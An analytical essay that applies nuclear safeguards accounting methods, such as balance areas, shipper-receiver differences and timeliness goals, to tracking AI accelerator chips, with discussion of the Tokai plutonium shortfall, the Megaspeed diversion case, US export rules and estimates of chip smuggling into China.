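The end of final testing is probably the best place to start accounting for chips, because a packaged accelerator that has passed its tests is the first product in the supply chain that a buyer can put straight into a server. Similarly, full accountancy in nuclear safeguards starts when uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched. The IAEA handbook covers reporting for material that has not reached this stage separately.

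Dies still need an account before that point, but it can be simpler. A wafer's number and a die's position on that wafer together work as a provisional serial number for the die. Chipmakers can write this information into fuses on the die during testing. The register can then link each accelerator to the dies inside it.

Suppose a factory processes 100 wafers with 60 dies each, and every accelerator contains two dies. If 80 percent of the 6,000 dies pass, the packager receives 4,800 and assembles 2,400 accelerators. If 5 percent of those fail the final test, 2,280 get a serial number. The die account closes like this:

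**6,000 dies = 1,200 rejected dies + 240 dies in failed packages + 4,560 dies in accelerators**

A dishonest company can hide chips in either of the first two terms, and the two need different checks. An accelerator needs high-bandwidth memory, which comes in stacks from only two or three companies. Suppose the fab records 240 good dies as rejects and someone secretly builds 120 accelerators from them. At eight stacks per accelerator, the builder needs 960 stacks that appear in no declared package. A separate account for memory could reveal this.

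The memory account does not help if the packager instead records 120 working accelerators as failures, because their memory is supposedly inside the failed packages. Only a retest of the rejects would reveal the false record. Dies stored before packaging also need regular counts, because a company can stockpile them for months and they are small enough to carry out in a bag.

### A few large zones or many small ones

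Small zones help locate a loss, but testing each zone separately can miss a theft spread across several. This holds for counts as well as for the measured balances in Avenhaus and Jaech's theorem.

Suppose a company has seven sites, and an average of two missing serial numbers in total remain unexplained after staff investigate. An inspector could raise an alarm if the total reaches six, or instead test each site separately and raise an alarm if any site reaches three. Both rules have a false alarm probability of about 2 percent. The table assumes that errors are independent and equally common at every site, and that staff never explain away a real theft.

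| Theft | Chance that the total signals | Chance that at least one site signals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 chips from one site | 32% | 100% |
| 6 chips, 2 from each of three sites | 100% | 58% |
| 7 chips, 1 from each site | 100% | 21% |

An inspector can run both tests, with a slightly higher false alarm rate, so small zones need not weaken detection. They do take more work, because staff have to record and reconcile more transfers. If a company's chips cross its outer boundary 105,000 times a year and 0.5 percent of the records are wrong, staff have 525 errors to trace. Separate zones for the seven sites might add 20,000 transfers and 100 errors, and separate zones for every hall within the sites might add another 60,000 transfers and 300 errors. The extra work depends on how often chips cross the boundaries, so it makes sense to draw them where chips rarely move.

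Serial numbers also make very small zones less useful than they are for plutonium. If a chip is missing, the company's records already show the hall and rack where somebody last saw it. A formal boundary adds a second party who signed for the chip, which matters most where custody changes, such as at a repair shop. Within one company's site, the same people would usually sign on both sides of a boundary.

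Confidentiality is another reason for larger zones. Fabs guard their yields closely, and a hall-by-hall register could help thieves or show competitors how much capacity a customer rents. If a fab were a single zone, inspectors could count wafers in, wafers out and scrap without seeing the process steps. But anyone who sees both the wafer count and the accelerator count can still estimate the yield, so the inspectorate would have to keep those counts secret.

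A reasonable starting point is therefore one zone for each site, with repair and destruction always separate. Individual halls would need their own zones only if different companies control them.

### What a treaty would cover

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues comes closest to covering the whole chain. Its monitoring would start with the fabrication of logic dies and high-bandwidth memory and continue through packaging, testing and server assembly until the chips are in a monitored facility. This is more practical because TSMC fabricates around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, so a handful of sites would make up most of the first two zones.

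Consolidating chips in monitored facilities leaves fewer places to count and fewer transfers between them, but concentrations of up to 16 H100-equivalents could remain outside. A thousand H100-equivalents could in principle be hidden in 63 such holdings, and the rule on concentrations would not by itself reveal that one buyer controlled them all.

Nuclear safeguards classify small users as "locations outside facilities", which normally hold one effective kilogram of nuclear material or less. A state can group many of them into a single balance area. A chip regime could do the same for universities and small firms. Each holder would report its chips' serial numbers once a year, and every sale from a large facility to a small holder would appear as a transfer instead of a removal from the books.

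That requires somebody to keep accounts for the whole country. The IAEA handbook describes accounting at three levels: the balance area, the facility and the state. For chips, the national level barely exists. In December 2026, Malaysia's trade minister told parliament that the authorities did not know who was importing Nvidia's advanced chips, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). The minister asked the United States for a list. Malaysia had ordered all 117 of its approved data center projects not to do business with seven firms that the United States had blacklisted over suspected diversion to China. Without import records, Malaysia can't easily check whether chips have left the country.

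### What US law covers in December 2026

US export controls cover parts of the chain, but no US system closes a balance. The newest control is *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that handles export licenses. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. Those reports could supply the "receipts" side of a balance, but closing it would also require a count of the chips at their destination.

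The rule affects fabs and packagers too. They have to presume that certain advanced logic chips are for data centers. The bureau has narrowed their options for overcoming this presumption when the chip's designer lacks approval, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This makes it harder to pass off an accelerator as something else, but it doesn't give the government a count of the dies.

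The rule also covers a form of diversion that no balance can detect, in which a data center rents computing power to a company in China without moving any chips. Exporters now need a license if they know that a data center will provide more than 12 million points of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. That is roughly 760 H100s, at about 15,800 points each. The requirement also applies if the data center takes on such customers later. Enforcing it requires customer records.

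The Chip Security Act, which would come closer to chip accounting, was not yet law in early December. The House Foreign Affairs Committee announced its approval of the bill on 26 March (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

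*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a version of the bill that its sponsor offered in June, shows how such a law might work, though the final wording could still change. Within a year of enactment, Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that goes to a foreign country or moves within one. The options include tracking by location signals and periodic inventories at the customer's site. A US company, or another company that Commerce considers reliable, could instead state regularly that all its chips are accounted for. A US company would also have to certify that it controls the chips' operation, repair and disposal.

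Commerce could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and require anyone involved in making, selling or transferring the chip to supply the information. This would be the kind of registry that the treaty proposals describe, but the text does not direct Commerce to apply the security requirements to companies that only fabricate chips for others, or to any chips inside the United States. If a smuggler bought a server in Texas and shipped it abroad without declaring it, no foreign account would show a shortage, because the server would never have been recorded in one.

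Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the registry is optional, although it could later help to verify a treaty. This is Rehman's most important criticism, because inventories at single sites can't show where a missing chip went unless somebody combines them. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, also argues that "periodic" inspections give owners time to hide evidence. But nuclear operators announce their inventories weeks ahead, and announced counts also work for serial-numbered chips if all sites count on the same day, so that no site can lend chips to another. Surprise visits would still help to detect chips that are brought back only for the count.

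Chip owners or outside auditors would have to do most of the counting, because Commerce would have too few staff. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that the committee's version of the bill would require ten more employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. CBO expected these employees to write rules, process licenses, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. Even if all ten only scanned chips, at five minutes per chip, they would scan about 240,000 a year.

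Nvidia's software could automate the count of running servers, though not of spares or chips in transit. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool to verify the identity and location of their chips. According to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), the tool already monitored more than 100,000 GPUs, and Nvidia also checks customers' sites after shipment.

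Location data is much less precise than a zone boundary. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, that location data is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to reliably tell a data center in Singapore from one just across the strait in Malaysia. A chip could therefore move from one country's account to the other's without a visible change in its location data.

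## What if sender and receiver report different amounts?

Plutonium or chips can also disappear in transit between sites. If the sender records what it sent and the receiver records what it received, neither site's inventory difference shows the loss. Inspectors therefore also check the shipper-receiver difference, which is the amount the sender reports for a shipment minus the amount the receiver measures.

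### One shipment and a running total

If the two measurements are independent, with standard deviations σₛ for the sender and σᵣ for the receiver, the usual test is:

**Signal if the difference, in either direction, exceeds 2√(σₛ² + σᵣ²)**

This gives a false alarm probability of about 5 percent. *Uncertain to Unambiguous* (Coleman 2023) describes how a fuel plant applies the test to cylinders of enriched uranium. A receiver that doesn't know the sender's error figures can use twice its own variance in the test if both use similar instruments. US rules for plants that handle low-enriched uranium require an operator to resolve a difference that is statistically significant and exceeds 500 grams of uranium-235.

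Suppose a cylinder contains 60 kg of uranium-235, and each party has a random error of 0.1 percent and a systematic error of 0.05 percent. The combined standard deviation is 95 grams and the limit is 190 grams. If the sender's figure is 60 grams higher than the receiver's for every cylinder, no single shipment comes close to the limit. The running total grows steadily, though, and there are two ways to calculate a limit for it:

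| Cylinders received | Running total (g) | Limit if errors are new each time (g) | Limit if biases persist (g) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60 | 190 | 190 |
| 5 | 300 | 424 | 569 |
| 10 | 600 | 600 | 1,004 |
| 20 | 1,200 | 849 | 1,859 |
| 40 | 2,400 | 1,200 | 3,560 |

Coleman adds up the variances of all the shipments, which gives the third column, and treats the result as equal to the limit for one shipment containing all the material. The two are equal only if there are no systematic errors. With persistent biases, the fourth column is correct, and a gap of 60 grams per cylinder never exceeds it. The smaller limit, in the third column, helps show whether two plants consistently disagree, and here the gap would exceed it at the eleventh cylinder. The larger limit is the better guide to whether uranium is missing, because ordinary calibration errors at the two plants could produce the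 whole gap. Coleman writes that small biases between facilities are normal, so a running total almost never comes to zero.

Poor measurements raise this limit too. Coleman also describes an alternative for sudden losses, in which the receiver assumes that an important amount is missing until the measurements show otherwise. If the important amount is 500 grams and the margin is two standard deviations, a cylinder passes if the difference is below 310 grams. If the combined standard deviation were 300 grams instead of 95, the usual test would accept a difference of 550 grams, while the alternative would accept no cylinder.

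Some receivers only weigh a cylinder and accept the sender's laboratory results. Weighing would probably reveal a theft during transport, but a bias in the sender's laboratory would enter the receiver's books and might appear years later as an inventory difference. Coleman recommends that such plants analyze at least 15 randomly chosen batches per balance period. When both parties have measured the material, *Resolution of shipper-receiver differences*, a report from Battelle's Pacific Northwest laboratory, recommends a weighted average of their results, like the one K. B. Stewart used for opening stocks.

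### The 206 kilograms at Tokai

This problem is harder at a reprocessing plant, because the sender, a power station, can't measure the plutonium in spent fuel. It estimates the amount with a computer code that models how the fuel burned in the reactor. The first measurement comes after the reprocessing plant has chopped up the fuel, dissolved it and filtered the solution into an input tank.

At the Tokai reprocessing plant in Japan, these differences had accumulated since 1977. In January 2003 the government announced that the measured plutonium was 206 kg below the power stations' estimates. Dawn's *Plutonium 'missing' at Japanese N-plant* (2003) described this as enough for 25 nuclear bombs, which is roughly 206 kg divided by the significant quantity of 8 kg. The same report quoted an official who blamed the shortfall mostly on measurement problems and miscalculations.

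On 1 April the science ministry published a revised figure of 59 kg. Its paper, MEXT's *核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況* (2003), on improvements to the plant's accounting, explains the other 147 kg:

| Step | Plutonium (kg) |
| --- | --- |
| Shortfall from 1977 to September 2002 | 206 |
| Stuck to discarded pieces of fuel cladding | −12 |
| Decayed before 1994, between leaving the power station and reaching the input tank | −29 |
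| Went into liquid waste without passing through the input tank | −106 |
| Remaining difference | 59 |

The operator had underestimated how much plutonium stuck to the cladding, the metal tubes that hold the fuel. It worked out the 12 kg with a neutron detector it had developed with Los Alamos. The 29 kg was radioactive decay from the years before 1994. The operator had excluded decay from the difference since then but had not corrected the earlier records.

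The largest item was undissolved residue. When workers washed the filters, some of the residue went straight to the tanks for highly radioactive waste, so nobody measured it as input. Improved analysis showed 94 kg of plutonium in those tanks, and another 17 kg had already gone to the plant that turns the waste into glass. The total is 110 kg after rounding, of which about 4 kg had passed through the input tank before becoming waste. That leaves 106 kg that was not measured as input.

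More than half of the original gap was real plutonium in waste tanks, so the ministry's explanation, reported by The Japan Times, that the discrepancy resulted from a computational error is misleading. The IAEA had found signs of this plutonium years earlier. According to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*, the agency arranged in 1996 to sample the waste and told Japan in 1998 that its results differed from the operator's declarations. The ministry conceded that the correction had taken too long.

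The remaining 59 kg is about 0.9 percent of the plutonium processed. The ministry attributed it to errors in measurement and calculation, and the IAEA confirmed the revised figures. For 59 kg to lie within two standard deviations of zero, the combined standard deviation must be at least 29.5 kg, or 0.43 percent. A persistent bias in the input measurement could contribute 0.3 percent even if the plant met the IAEA's 2022 target values. The reactor estimates would then also need an error of only about 0.3 percent, which is modest for such a calculation.

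The explanation proves little, because a test with a standard deviation of 29.5 kg and a false alarm probability of 5 percent would detect a loss of 8 kg only about 8 percent of the time. The IAEA said it remained confident that nobody had diverted any material. That confidence has to rest mostly on its inspections, seals and cameras, because the difference can't rule out a diversion of several significant quantities.

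### Mirror statistics for chips

If a sender lists 400 accelerators and the receiver finds 398, someone can look for the other two. Outsiders rarely see packing lists, but governments publish trade statistics, so analysts can compare one country's reported exports with its partner's reported imports. These paired figures are called mirror statistics. The gap between them is a shipper-receiver difference for whole countries, and it can arise for many innocent reasons.

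In the following invented example, one country reports server exports worth $2,000 million to another in a quarter, and the second country reports imports of only $1,500 million:

| Adjustment | Change ($ million) | Remaining gap ($ million) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reported exports minus reported imports | | 500 |
| Take freight and insurance out of the import figure | +29 | 529 |
| Allow for servers in transit at the start and end of the quarter | −90 | 439 |
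| Add boards that the importing country recorded as computer parts | −120 | 319 |
| Subtract servers that only passed through a free-trade zone on the way to a third country | −200 | 119 |
| Subtract servers invoiced to a company in the importing country but delivered elsewhere | −100 | 19 |

Freight and insurance widen the gap because countries usually include them in the value of imports but not of exports. Customs codes are also a problem because they group goods by type, not computing power. AI servers fall under heading 8471 of the international tariff system, which covers computers in general, including laptops, while loose accelerator boards may go under 8473 as computer parts.

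The $19 million gap is what remains after five rough corrections. If each correction has a standard deviation of 20 percent of its size and the errors are independent, the gap has a standard deviation of $54 million. At a false alarm probability of 5 percent, servers worth about $180 million would have to be missing for a 95 percent chance of detection. That is about 4,800 accelerators if a server with eight of them costs $300,000.

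Converting the dollar value of exports into a number of accelerators also requires assuming a price. If a server with eight accelerators sells for $250,000, exports of $2 billion contain 64,000 accelerators; at $400,000, they contain 40,000. Customs forms may include quantities, but the unit counted can be a board, a server or a whole rack.

Billing addresses can create even larger discrepancies. In early 2025 a senior Singaporean official said that Nvidia chips physically shipped to Singapore accounted for less than 1 percent of the company's revenue, according to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025). Companies in Singapore had paid for far more chips that were delivered elsewhere. An analyst who treated all sales billed to Singapore as exports to Singapore would find a very large gap between exports and imports, even if no chips had been smuggled.

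The opposite mistake, treating matching figures as proof that nothing was diverted, is more serious. A smuggler can import servers into Malaysia with correct papers and then send them to China under a false description. Reported exports to Malaysia would match Malaysia's reported imports, and the shipment to China would appear in neither Malaysia's nor China's figures for servers. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, cites press interviews with Chinese chip sellers. Most of these sellers worked with foreign shell companies and used simple tricks such as labeling shipments as tea or toys.

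### Megaspeed's imports and its data centers

Comparing a company's imports with the chips it has on site is more useful for this kind of smuggling. The best-known case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that grew out of a Chinese gaming firm and rents Nvidia chips to customers such as Alibaba. Malaysian and Indonesian customs data show that it imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025, according to Thairath Online. Nvidia cataloged servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites, according to a press report quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The difference is about 50,000 chips, or 37 percent of the imports.

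Some of the missing chips may have been in warehouses waiting for a data center, or at sites that Nvidia did not visit. The two totals could also be in different units. More than half of the imports were Blackwell chips, and the data center versions contain two dies each. If 100,000 of the 136,000 units were Blackwell dies, they would make only 50,000 accelerators, and the gap would disappear. That would be quite a coincidence, but we can't rule it out from two totals. Shipping delays are a weaker explanation, because Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). However, Epoch AI notes that Megaspeed had another supplier, the server maker Aivres.

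Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it obeys all applicable export laws. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that the company hired an American law firm in November 2026 to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs. Nvidia said in 2025 that it had found no evidence of diversion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*.

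AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation and that Malaysia is checking whether Megaspeed's local subsidiary re-exported chips. On 23 November the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist, citing a "significant risk" of diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes, however, that the listing rule does not say any diversion occurred.

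Days later, TechSpot's *Nvidia's newest Blackwell servers have turned up in a Shanghai data center* (2026) reported on filings that place such servers at a site tied to Megaspeed's founder. This makes diversion more plausible but does not show that those servers were among the 50,000.

### Estimating smuggling from both ends

Megaspeed is one of the two largest cases in Epoch AI's estimate of how much computing power smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute, reasons that every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then reach a buyer in China. It therefore estimates the same flow twice:

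| Evidence | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diversion outside China | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Resale inside China | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

Epoch AI's diversion estimate starts with indictments and press investigations covering about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The cases against employees of the server maker Supermicro (141,000 H100-equivalents) and against Megaspeed (111,000) make up almost 90 percent of that total. Epoch AI then lowers the total because some allegations may be false or exaggerated, and raises it to account for undetected smuggling. Its median guess is that a quarter of diversion has been detected. Epoch AI's report gives the 90 percent range for this share as 10 to 80 percent in one place and 10 to 60 percent in another.

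Epoch AI estimates resale by multiplying the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each handles in a year. It assumes 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, most of them selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It then adds about a fifth for chips that bypass this market.

This is a shipper-receiver comparison with very large errors, so the agreement between the two medians only weakly supports either estimate. If both estimates follow lognormal distributions, they would have to differ by a factor of about seven before a test at two standard deviations flagged the difference. They also aren't fully independent, because five of the smuggling cases appear in both. Epoch AI averages random draws from the two estimates, which narrows the combined range. If the estimates share errors, that range is too narrow.

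Any rough estimate of the chips diverted to China depends heavily on how many of Megaspeed's missing chips went there. Suppose half of them did, along with three quarters of the alleged Supermicro diversion and everything in the smaller cases. Multiplying the total by 80 percent for the accuracy of reports and dividing by the 25 percent detection rate gives about 610,000 H100-equivalents, close to Epoch AI's diversion estimate. The result falls to about 430,000 if none of Megaspeed's chips went to China and rises to about 790,000 if all the missing ones did.

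Epoch AI's median estimate would be roughly a third of China's computing power. CNAS earlier estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI based much of its resale-market model on that work, so the broad agreement between the two estimates isn't independent confirmation.

### Matching consignments

Serial numbers would let a registry answer several questions that these totals leave open. Suppose a manufacturer ships 50 servers containing 400 accelerators and sends the list of accelerator serials to the buyer and a registry. The buyer scans 384 on arrival, and the 16 missing serials belong to two servers. If those servers arrive on the next truck, the registry marks the shipment complete. If they haven't arrived after a month, investigators know which carrier had them and which serials to look for.

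Matching would also have revealed a problem like the one at Tokai much earlier. The difference there accumulated over 25 years, and the working group had to reconstruct its causes from old fuel and waste. A registry could list every unconfirmed consignment by age, so staff could trace each one while the people who handled it still remembered it.

In Megaspeed's case, investigators could list the serial numbers of the chips that Nvidia and Aivres delivered and remove those that the census finds. The remaining list would show whether 50,000 chips are missing or somebody confused dies with accelerators. Comparing the remaining serial numbers with those in the Shanghai data center could prove that particular chips had moved there. The suppliers would have to provide the list of deliveries, and somebody independent of Megaspeed would have to check the scans, because a company could otherwise report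 the serial numbers of chips it no longer has.

CNAS proposes that the US government require a notification for every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip. These notifications would provide the sender's record of each transfer, and the buyer's confirmation would provide the receiver's. Smugglers who control both the seller and the buyer could still confirm a sale without delivering the chips, so some reported deliveries would need a physical check.

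Even an accurate receipt only records what arrived on the day of delivery. If a buyer accepts a shipment and resells it a month later, the sender's and receiver's lists still agree, and only another count at the buyer's site can show that the chips are gone. In one case in Epoch AI's database, an order for 2,400 chips was so large that Nvidia sent staff to check that the servers had been installed properly, but the chips allegedly still went to China.

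## How often should a balance be closed?

If someone steals chips the day after a count, the theft may go unnoticed until the next one. The same is true of plutonium, so the IAEA has to decide how long a gap between counts it can accept. It starts from how quickly a state could turn stolen material into weapon parts.

### The IAEA's timeliness goals

The IAEA's conversion times don't include transporting the material or assembling the device. The IAEA assumes the state has already built any secret facilities it needs, tested the process on substitute materials and finished the non-nuclear parts. The longest acceptable delay between a diversion and its detection should roughly equal the conversion time.

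The agency's timeliness goals turn this principle into target detection times for abrupt diversions. Thomas Cochran's 2005 paper for the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center compares the two:

| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Unirradiated compounds of these, such as oxide | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
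| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Cochran considers seven to ten days a realistic time for making a bomb's parts, because Los Alamos seems to have made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. A state could therefore finish its parts weeks before the one-month deadline for detecting the theft, which makes that goal puzzling. Cochran also argues that even a month is too short for diplomatic pressure to stop a state. Meeting the goal might still deter a government that fears exposure, but it would rarely leave time to intervene.

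The goals apply to states where the IAEA has not concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity. It can accept longer delays in other states. The individual approaches it now writes for states also set how often it checks.

### Taking stock of a running plant

A one-month goal is awkward for a plant that must stop and clean out its equipment before every inventory. Near-real-time accountancy avoids the shutdown by estimating the stock while the process runs.

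Smith, Stirpe and Shipley (1980), in *Dynamic Materials Accounting Systems*, describe the basic design, in which engineers divide the plant into small balance areas, each containing one or more process steps. At a chosen cutoff time, the operator works out how much nuclear material each vessel contains. For example, a tank with 2,000 liters of solution at 5 grams of plutonium per liter holds 10 kg of plutonium.

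Some equipment is too difficult to sample, such as the columns in which plutonium passes from one liquid to another. The operator estimates its contents with a computer model, based on the flow and composition of what goes in. Cipiti, Severynse and colleagues (2015), in *Generic Quantitative Process Monitoring and Accountability Methodology for Fuel Cycle Facilities*, doubt that such models can have an error below 3 to 5 percent. That error is acceptable because the columns hold much less plutonium than the tanks around them.

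Very frequent balances are technically possible. *In-process inventory estimation in a reprocessing facility for near-real-time accounting* (Ellis, Ehinger and Plummer, 1981) reports hourly balances during demonstration runs at the Barnwell plant in South Carolina. The technique used routine process measurements and required no shutdown or extra samples. But Barnwell closed in 1983 without reprocessing spent fuel commercially, so the runs did not test the technique under normal production.

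The most precise measurements are also too slow for a daily balance. Cipiti and colleagues explain that the plutonium product tank at the Rokkasho reprocessing plant has a five-day cycle. A daily balance that used the laboratory result for that tank would be at least five days late, plus the time for the analysis. Instruments in the pipes can measure the plutonium concentration within seconds, but with an error of 1 to 2 percent. Flow and level readings are more precise, but they do not reveal a theft if the thief replaces the plutonium solution with an equal volume of something else.

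### Experience at Tokai and Rokkasho

Researchers began studying the method at the Tokai reprocessing plant in 1978. Sawahata, Ikawa and colleagues report in *An integrated Near-Real-Time Materials Accountancy Safeguards system* that a feasibility study found the method would meet the IAEA's goals for both quantity and timeliness. Field tests followed, and a publication list from the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA) includes a 1986 paper on them.

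The method did not come into regular use at Tokai until 1991, according to Ehinger and Johnson. It let inspectors evaluate each month's inventory difference earlier, but the software was hard to use and the results needed regular interpretation. More seriously, the operator had no reliable figures for its measurement errors. Without them, nobody could calculate a trustworthy detection probability, so the early conclusion about quantity was too confident.

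Setting the cutoff was also difficult because solution kept moving while staff took readings. The operator had to choose a time when most of the plutonium was in calibrated tanks, then collect all the data for that moment. Inspectors had limited time to verify the figures. The IAEA kept one inspector on each of three shifts whenever the plant was running, and sent more for the monthly inventory.

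The safeguards plan at Rokkasho combines a full inventory once a year, after the process is flushed out, with a monthly interim balance. The automatic sampling system can't sample many vessels at once, so inspectors could not get enough samples at the monthly cutoff. They therefore sample a few randomly chosen vessels about every ten days.

All this is expensive for the operator. It built scale models of the extraction columns and the evaporator to develop formulas for their contents. It also had to cut away parts inside the input tank, at great cost, because trapped air was distorting the readings. The plant has more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 surveillance cameras, though many of these also serve other purposes. Ehinger and Johnson give no total cost but expect the operator to bear the largest share of the burden.

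### What extra balances can detect

The table shows what an operator gains from this effort at the hypothetical plant that handles 1,000 kg of plutonium a year. The inspector tests each balance separately and keeps the total false alarm probability at 5 percent a year. Each stock measurement has an error of 1 kg, biases last all year, and the calculation treats the tests as independent.

| Balances per year | Sigma of each balance (kg) | Chance of catching 8 kg taken at once | Chance of catching 8 kg taken evenly over the year |
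| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5.7 | 41% | 41% |
| 12 | 1.5 | 99.6% | 16% |
| 52 | 1.4 | 99% | 7% |
| 250 | 1.4 | 98% | 5% |

Monthly balances make an abrupt loss much easier to detect, because each contains only a twelfth of the year's throughput error. Closing balances more often than monthly allows earlier detection but adds no power, because the error in the two stock measurements stays the same however short the period is, and the alarm threshold has to rise with the number of tests.

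The gain also depends on good stock measurements. An error of 1 kg on 50 kg may be realistic after a cleanout but optimistic for a running plant. If the error were 2.5 kg, a monthly balance would detect the abrupt loss only 35 percent of the time, less often than the annual balance.

When the loss is spread over the whole year, a test on the sum of the 12 monthly balances has the same 41 percent chance of detecting it as a test on a single annual balance. By Avenhaus and Jaech's theorem, no test can guarantee a higher chance. If the inspector reserves half of the 5 percent false alarm probability for the monthly tests, the annual test's chance of detection drops to 29 percent. Sequential tests can be better at detecting losses that start or stop during the year.

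Frequent balances also narrow the search after an alarm, from a year's records for the whole plant to one month and one balance area.

### How long a prohibited training run takes

For stolen chips, the closest equivalent of conversion time is how long they would need to finish a training run that a treaty prohibits. Draft treaties usually measure the size of a run by its total number of arithmetic operations, so

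**Training time = limit on operations / (number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilization)**

An H100 can theoretically do about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision. At 40 percent utilization (the share of theoretical speed achieved in practice), 10,000 H100s do 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and reach 10²⁴ operations in 250,000 seconds, or about three days.

The proposed limits on training compute differ by a factor of 1,000. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training above 10²⁴ operations. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, mention 10²⁵ as a possible initial ceiling. Koopmanschap and Barten list a limit of 10²⁷ for two other proposals, *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* (2023).

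| Stolen chips | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 H100s | 289 days | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 29 days | 289 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 7 hours | 3 days | 289 days |

The answer ranges from hours to centuries, whereas the IAEA's conversion times range from a week to a year. A treaty's limit on training therefore largely determines how often someone has to count the chips.

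At 40 percent utilization, a run at the limit of 10²⁴ operations takes about 29,000 H100-days, so 320 stolen H100s could finish one in 90 days. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, states update their chip registers at least every 90 days. The register alone would therefore be too slow to enforce the draft's limit against a theft of that size, although the draft also provides for inspectors with ongoing access to the chips.

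The real time could be shorter. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles an H100's speed, and 50 percent utilization. On those assumptions, 130 chips could finish in 90 days. Their draft also sets a stricter limit of 10²³ operations for further training of existing models, which 10,000 H100s could reach in seven hours.

Better algorithms would shorten the time further. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If a treaty lowered its limit at the same rate, a training time of 29 days would shrink to about three days within two years. *Keep the Future Human* would let an international agency lower the limit for this reason, or raise it if that seemed safe.

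In another respect, the table is pessimistic, because it assumes that a secret data center is ready, with power, cooling and working software. The IAEA likewise assumes for plutonium that everything else is ready. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find undisguised sites above that size. A site with 1,000 H100s is much harder to spot, but it needs ten times as long for the same run. Regular counts therefore have the most time to reveal missing chips when the cluster is small, which is also when satellites are least likely to find it.

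### Yearly counts, monthly counts and daily check-ins

Suppose a company has 100,000 accelerators, 96,000 in running servers and 4,000 on shelves or in repair. Scanning a chip by hand takes five minutes. Fifty chips leave each day, and a clerk records each departure two days late. The company could scan every chip by hand once a year or once a month. It could also have its servers automatically report the serial numbers of their accelerators every day (a check-in) and scan only the other 4,000 by hand each month.

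| | Yearly count | Monthly count | Daily check-in, monthly scan of the rest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hours of scanning per year | 8,300 | 100,000 | 4,000 |
| Departed chips that look missing, per year | 100 | 1,200 | up to 18,000 |
| False alarms per year, at 5% per comparison | 0.05 | 0.6 | 18 |
| Longest wait for the next comparison | 1 year | 1 month | 1 day in servers, 1 month elsewhere |

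A full monthly count by hand would occupy almost 60 people all year. Check-ins avoid most of this work but produce far more apparent discrepancies. At any moment, the records still list 100 chips that have left, and more frequent comparisons find more of these temporary errors. The company can eliminate them by waiting a week for late postings before it compares the lists. This delay is minor for a yearly count but makes a daily check-in seven times slower.

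The false alarm rate is easier to control. If each comparison leaves an average of two newly missing chips unexplained, the inspector can raise an alarm at six for yearly counts, seven for monthly counts and ten for daily counts. This produces no more than about one false alarm every 20 years, if the errors are independent.

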